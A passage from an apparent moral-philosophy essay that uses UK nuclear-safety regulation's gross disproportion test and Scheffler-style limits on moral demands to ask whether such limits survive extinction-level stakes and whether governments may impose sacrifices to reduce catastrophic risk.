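In practice, a duty with a limit can also drift towards minimisation. According to the UK government's guidance for the nuclear industry, *Ways of Working* (2025), the legal duty is "not the same as risk or dose minimisation or elimination at any cost". Companies had reported that it was hard to tell when they had provided enough evidence of safety. This sometimes led to overcautious decisions that added costs and even increased other risks. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, Bassett et al., 2025) lists risk aversion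 first among three regulatory causes of high costs and delays. Industry has an interest in complaining about regulation, but these reports suggest that people responsible for safety find it hard to stop when they have no clear stopping point.

The review recommended a less strict test. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, explains that precautions would have to be proportionate, and a company could refuse one without showing that its cost was grossly disproportionate. In an earlier case, a judge had called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the law. According to the UK government's summary, the review also recommended that the government, not individual regulators, set the national standard for tolerable risk. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government is acting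 on all the recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. Suppose a precaution is proportionate only if it costs no more than the reduction in risk is worth. With a weight of 10,000, the government would still have to move from B to C, but it could stop at C because moving to D costs ten times what the reduction is worth. Under the gross disproportion test, it could stop at C only if the limit was below ten times, and a limit of 20 times would require it to move to D.

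### Whether limits on demands survive very large stakes

Limits on moral demands seem most plausible when the stakes are modest. Few people think someone must give up their career to prevent a stranger's broken arm. Samuel Scheffler suggested protecting people from excessive demands by letting them give their own interests more weight than other people's, up to some multiple. If the multiple is 1,000, a person may refuse to die to save 999 strangers but not to save 1,001.

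A limit of this kind soon stops applying when humanity's survival is at stake. With eight billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million prevents 8,000 expected deaths. Someone who could do this by giving up their life would have to do so, even though their sacrifice would almost certainly make no difference. If the 10²³ people who Bostrom thought could live in our supercluster also count, a reduction of one in 10¹⁹ would be enough to require the same sacrifice.

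The gross disproportion test has the same weakness. Suppose, as before, that policy A's 100 units represent good lives for ten billion people. Moving from C to D then gives up the equivalent of five billion good lives and prevents five million expected deaths, so the sacrifice is 1,000 times the benefit. If 10²³ future lives also depend on humanity's survival, the move saves 5 × 10¹⁹ expected lives, and the benefit is ten billion times the sacrifice. The result therefore depends on how much future lives count, and hardly at all on whether the test allows sacrifices of three or 20 times the benefit.

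A fixed limit would still apply, because it does not depend on the stakes. Suppose nobody has to give up more than 10% of their income for humanity's future. Astronomers then discover an asteroid that will certainly destroy humanity in 200 years unless the present generation diverts it, at a cost of 11% of everyone's income. Under the fixed limit, people would be allowed to refuse to pay and let humanity end. Most people who accept any duty to prevent extinction would find that very hard to believe.

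A more plausible limit would rise with the stakes up to some maximum. For example, people might have to give up luxuries to prevent a catastrophe but never the things they need for a decent life. Such a limit would let the asteroid programme go ahead and would probably rule out a duty to live under total surveillance. It still faces a hard case when people have reached the maximum and a small further sacrifice might be the only way to prevent certain extinction. Someone could accept an exception there without accepting D, which makes everyone much worse off to reduce the risk by 0.05 percentage points.

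Limits designed for individuals also need some adjusting before they apply to governments. Chappell's limit concerns willpower, and Scheffler's protects a person's freedom to pursue their own life. A government has no life of its own to protect, and its citizens bear most of the burden of what it does. Its reason to stop at C must therefore be that citizens have claims against losing their privacy, liberty and prosperity for so small a reduction in risk. A citizen may volunteer to give up more than morality requires, but that does not entitle the government to impose the same sacrifice on everyone else. If the citizens' claims are strong enough to rule out D, they outweigh a real reduction in the probability of catastrophe, and premise 1 is false.
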